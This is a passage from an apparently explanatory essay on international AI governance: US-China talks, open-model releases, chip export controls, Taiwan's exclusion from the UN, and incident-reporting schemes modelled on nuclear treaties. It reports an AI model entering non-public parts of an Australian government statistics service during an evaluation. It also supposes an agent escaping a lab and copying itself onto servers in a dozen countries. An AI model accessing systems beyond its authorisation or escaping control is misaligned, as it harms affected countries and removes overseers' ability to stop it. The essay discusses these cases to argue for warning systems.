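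The relationship may not last either. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a scandal over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump told Xi that their countries were "never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). That assurance depends on both men staying in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

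### Open models

Once a developer releases an open model, neither a small group of countries nor the whole UN can get every copy back. A government could ban the model's use, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will not obey the ban. The useful time to intervene is before release, when only the governments that host developers have control.

This seems to favour a small group, but the United States and China would not be enough. France's Mistral publishes open models, and a company in another country could do so too. If the United States and China restricted releases above some level of danger, users would turn to whichever developer was still publishing. The group would have to include every country with a developer near that level, and it would have to grow as training became cheaper.

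China would also find such a deal difficult. Bessent complains that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, whereas Chinese diplomats recommend open models to developing countries, many of which want them. If the United States and China agreed to stop releasing the most capable open models, much of the Group of 77 would see two rich powers denying others technology they kept for themselves. The group couldn't stop the deal, but its members would have little reason to help enforce it and could welcome developers who wanted to avoid it.

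Universal membership is more useful for dealing with the consequences of frontier AI. If researchers discovered that a widely used open model helped people break into water systems, every country with a water system would need the warning and the repairs. A group of two countries would have no good reason to withhold the warning, but also no regular way to pass it on to the other 191 UN members.

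### Chips from a country without a seat

Control over chips is the main reason to think outsiders cannot undo a deal. Frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. The most advanced chips also require machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. A few governments could therefore deny chips to any developer that moved abroad to escape the rules.

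American officials already do something similar to China. Chinese organisations that could not buy the best chips rented them in other countries, as critics of small groups would predict. The Commerce Department tried to stop this with its November restrictions, which will test whether Washington can control what happens in foreign data centres because the chips inside are American designs. If it can, a small group can enforce a limit well beyond its own borders. But this power will weaken as China builds more of its own chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind".

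The UN is poorly placed to help, because Taiwan isn't a member. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative, so Taiwan has no vote in the Assembly and its government could not send a delegation to the Global Dialogue. If the UN's members agreed to track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, the most important factories would be in Taiwan, which would have had no part in the decision.

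A deal between the United States and China would also leave out Taiwan, because Beijing claims the island and would refuse to negotiate with its government as an equal. Even Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, handles Taiwan separately. Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan endorsed the initiative's principles through its own joint statement.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) gets around the problem by admitting "economies" rather than states, which lets Taiwan belong under the name Chinese Taipei. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea are also members, so APEC includes most of the important chip makers apart from the Netherlands. But its decisions aren't binding, and Beijing might object to using it for anything that looked like security. Taiwan could also follow rules it had not helped to write, as it did in 2017 when it cut off trade with North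 Korea to match UN sanctions, although it had no duty to.

### An agent in somebody else's computers

An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

The new American channel to China would not have helped Australia. Washington can use it to warn Beijing about an American model, but not to warn another country whose computers the model has entered. Australia is a close ally and has other ways to get American officials' attention, but Bolivia or Malawi would probably have to rely on the company's goodwill.

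A more serious incident would require help from still more governments. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, American officials could shut down the machines in California, but they would need help from a dozen governments within hours to shut down the others. Not having a phone number for one of those governments could be enough to leave a copy running. Before the escape, the United States alone could have prevented it by requiring better security or by stopping the test.

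A few governments can prevent most accidents with frontier AI, because only a few supervise the developers. Containing an accident can require many more, and nobody can know in advance which ones. This is a strong reason to have a contact list covering all 193 UN members and a common form for reporting incidents, but a much weaker reason to negotiate limits on training with all of them.

The UN already has such a list for cyberattacks. Extending it to AI incidents would take little effort and would not require the United States to accept any UN governing authority. American officials might still refuse on principle, but they would have to explain why they object to sharing a warning system with Australia when one is useful with China.

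### A few governments first, the rest later

The small-group and universal approaches can be combined. The Center on International Cooperation describes three kinds of effort now under way: coalitions of like-minded countries, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's own processes, where the first two "might eventually meet". Nobody has arranged for this to happen, but governments have done something similar before.

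The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a committee of 18 countries in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then obtained changes, including the promise that nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty about ten months later, in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Seeking wider consent therefore added little time once the two rivals agreed. But China and France stayed out until 1992, and India never joined.

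Widening a deal can also cost money. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which gave them a reason to join. But China and India held back until richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. The UN's proposed AI fund is still empty, so anyone who expects developing countries to accept an AI deal later should ask what those countries will get in return.

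Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a combined design for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking that each properly regulated its developers. Participating governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. If a few large markets did this, other countries that wanted to trade with them would have a strong incentive to meet the standard. But the largest market is the United States, whose present government would be less willing than almost any other to let an international organisation certify it.

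Incident reporting would be an easier place to begin, perhaps in this order:

1. The United States and China agree on which AI incidents they will report to each other and publish the definition, though not the reports.
2. Other countries with advanced developers, such as Britain and France, adopt the same definition.
3. The Scientific Panel checks it against the incidents that researchers know about and points out what it misses.
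4. Governments include it in the "common understandings" that they are due to discuss at the Global Dialogue in 2027, along with a duty to warn any country whose systems an agent has entered.

The Panel could also define a reportable incident first, and Washington and Beijing could then adopt its definition. The two governments still have no public definition, and each may distrust one written by the other. Both might more easily accept one from the Panel, which has two American and two Chinese members among its 40. American officials would probably have to present the definition as their own, because the United States voted against appointing the Panel.

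Some governments would object to either order because others had written the first draft, as Cuba and Iran did even after accepting the cyber norms. A draft from two powers would be easier to defend if other governments could change it, as non-nuclear states changed the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But if 193 governments can amend a text by consensus, they can also remove anything specific from it. The solution is to let them add duties, such as the duty to warn a third country, but not change what the two powers have already promised each other.

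Secrecy also creates a conflict. The United States and China are likely to tell each other more in private, but the Panel can only assess what it sees. Its brief on the July break-in was good because both companies had disclosed what happened. If governments start to treat incidents as state secrets to be shared through a private channel, outsiders could know less than they do now. Airlines and regulators deal with a similar problem by removing names from many safety reports before sharing them. That would work for a failed safety test, but not for an event as well known as the break-in at Hugging Face.

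### Waiting for a crisis

Some observers doubt that any of these designs will succeed until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. This year's events partly support that view. The United States and China responded to several alarming but limited incidents by agreeing on a communication channel, but not on limits.

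The best historical example is Chernobyl. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials did not warn neighbouring countries, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It came into force a month later. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported it, though they agreed on little else at the time.

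Covid-19 is a warning against relying on a crisis to produce international agreement. It killed millions of people and disrupted every country, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a treaty on preparing for the next pandemic, and by then the United States was leaving the World Health Organization. A crisis can also make rivals blame each other. If an AI system developed in one country caused a disaster in another, the harmed country might first demand revenge rather than a treaty.

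Waiting also assumes that governments will still be able to respond after the first crisis. That is reasonable for a power cut, but less so for an AI system that people can no longer stop. The Panel's warning that clear evidence may come too late applies to evidence from disasters as well as from studies.

Even a government that expects no action before a crisis has good reason to prepare for one. Diplomats worked quickly after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines the year before on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. The guidelines were voluntary, but after the accident states turned much of their content into law.
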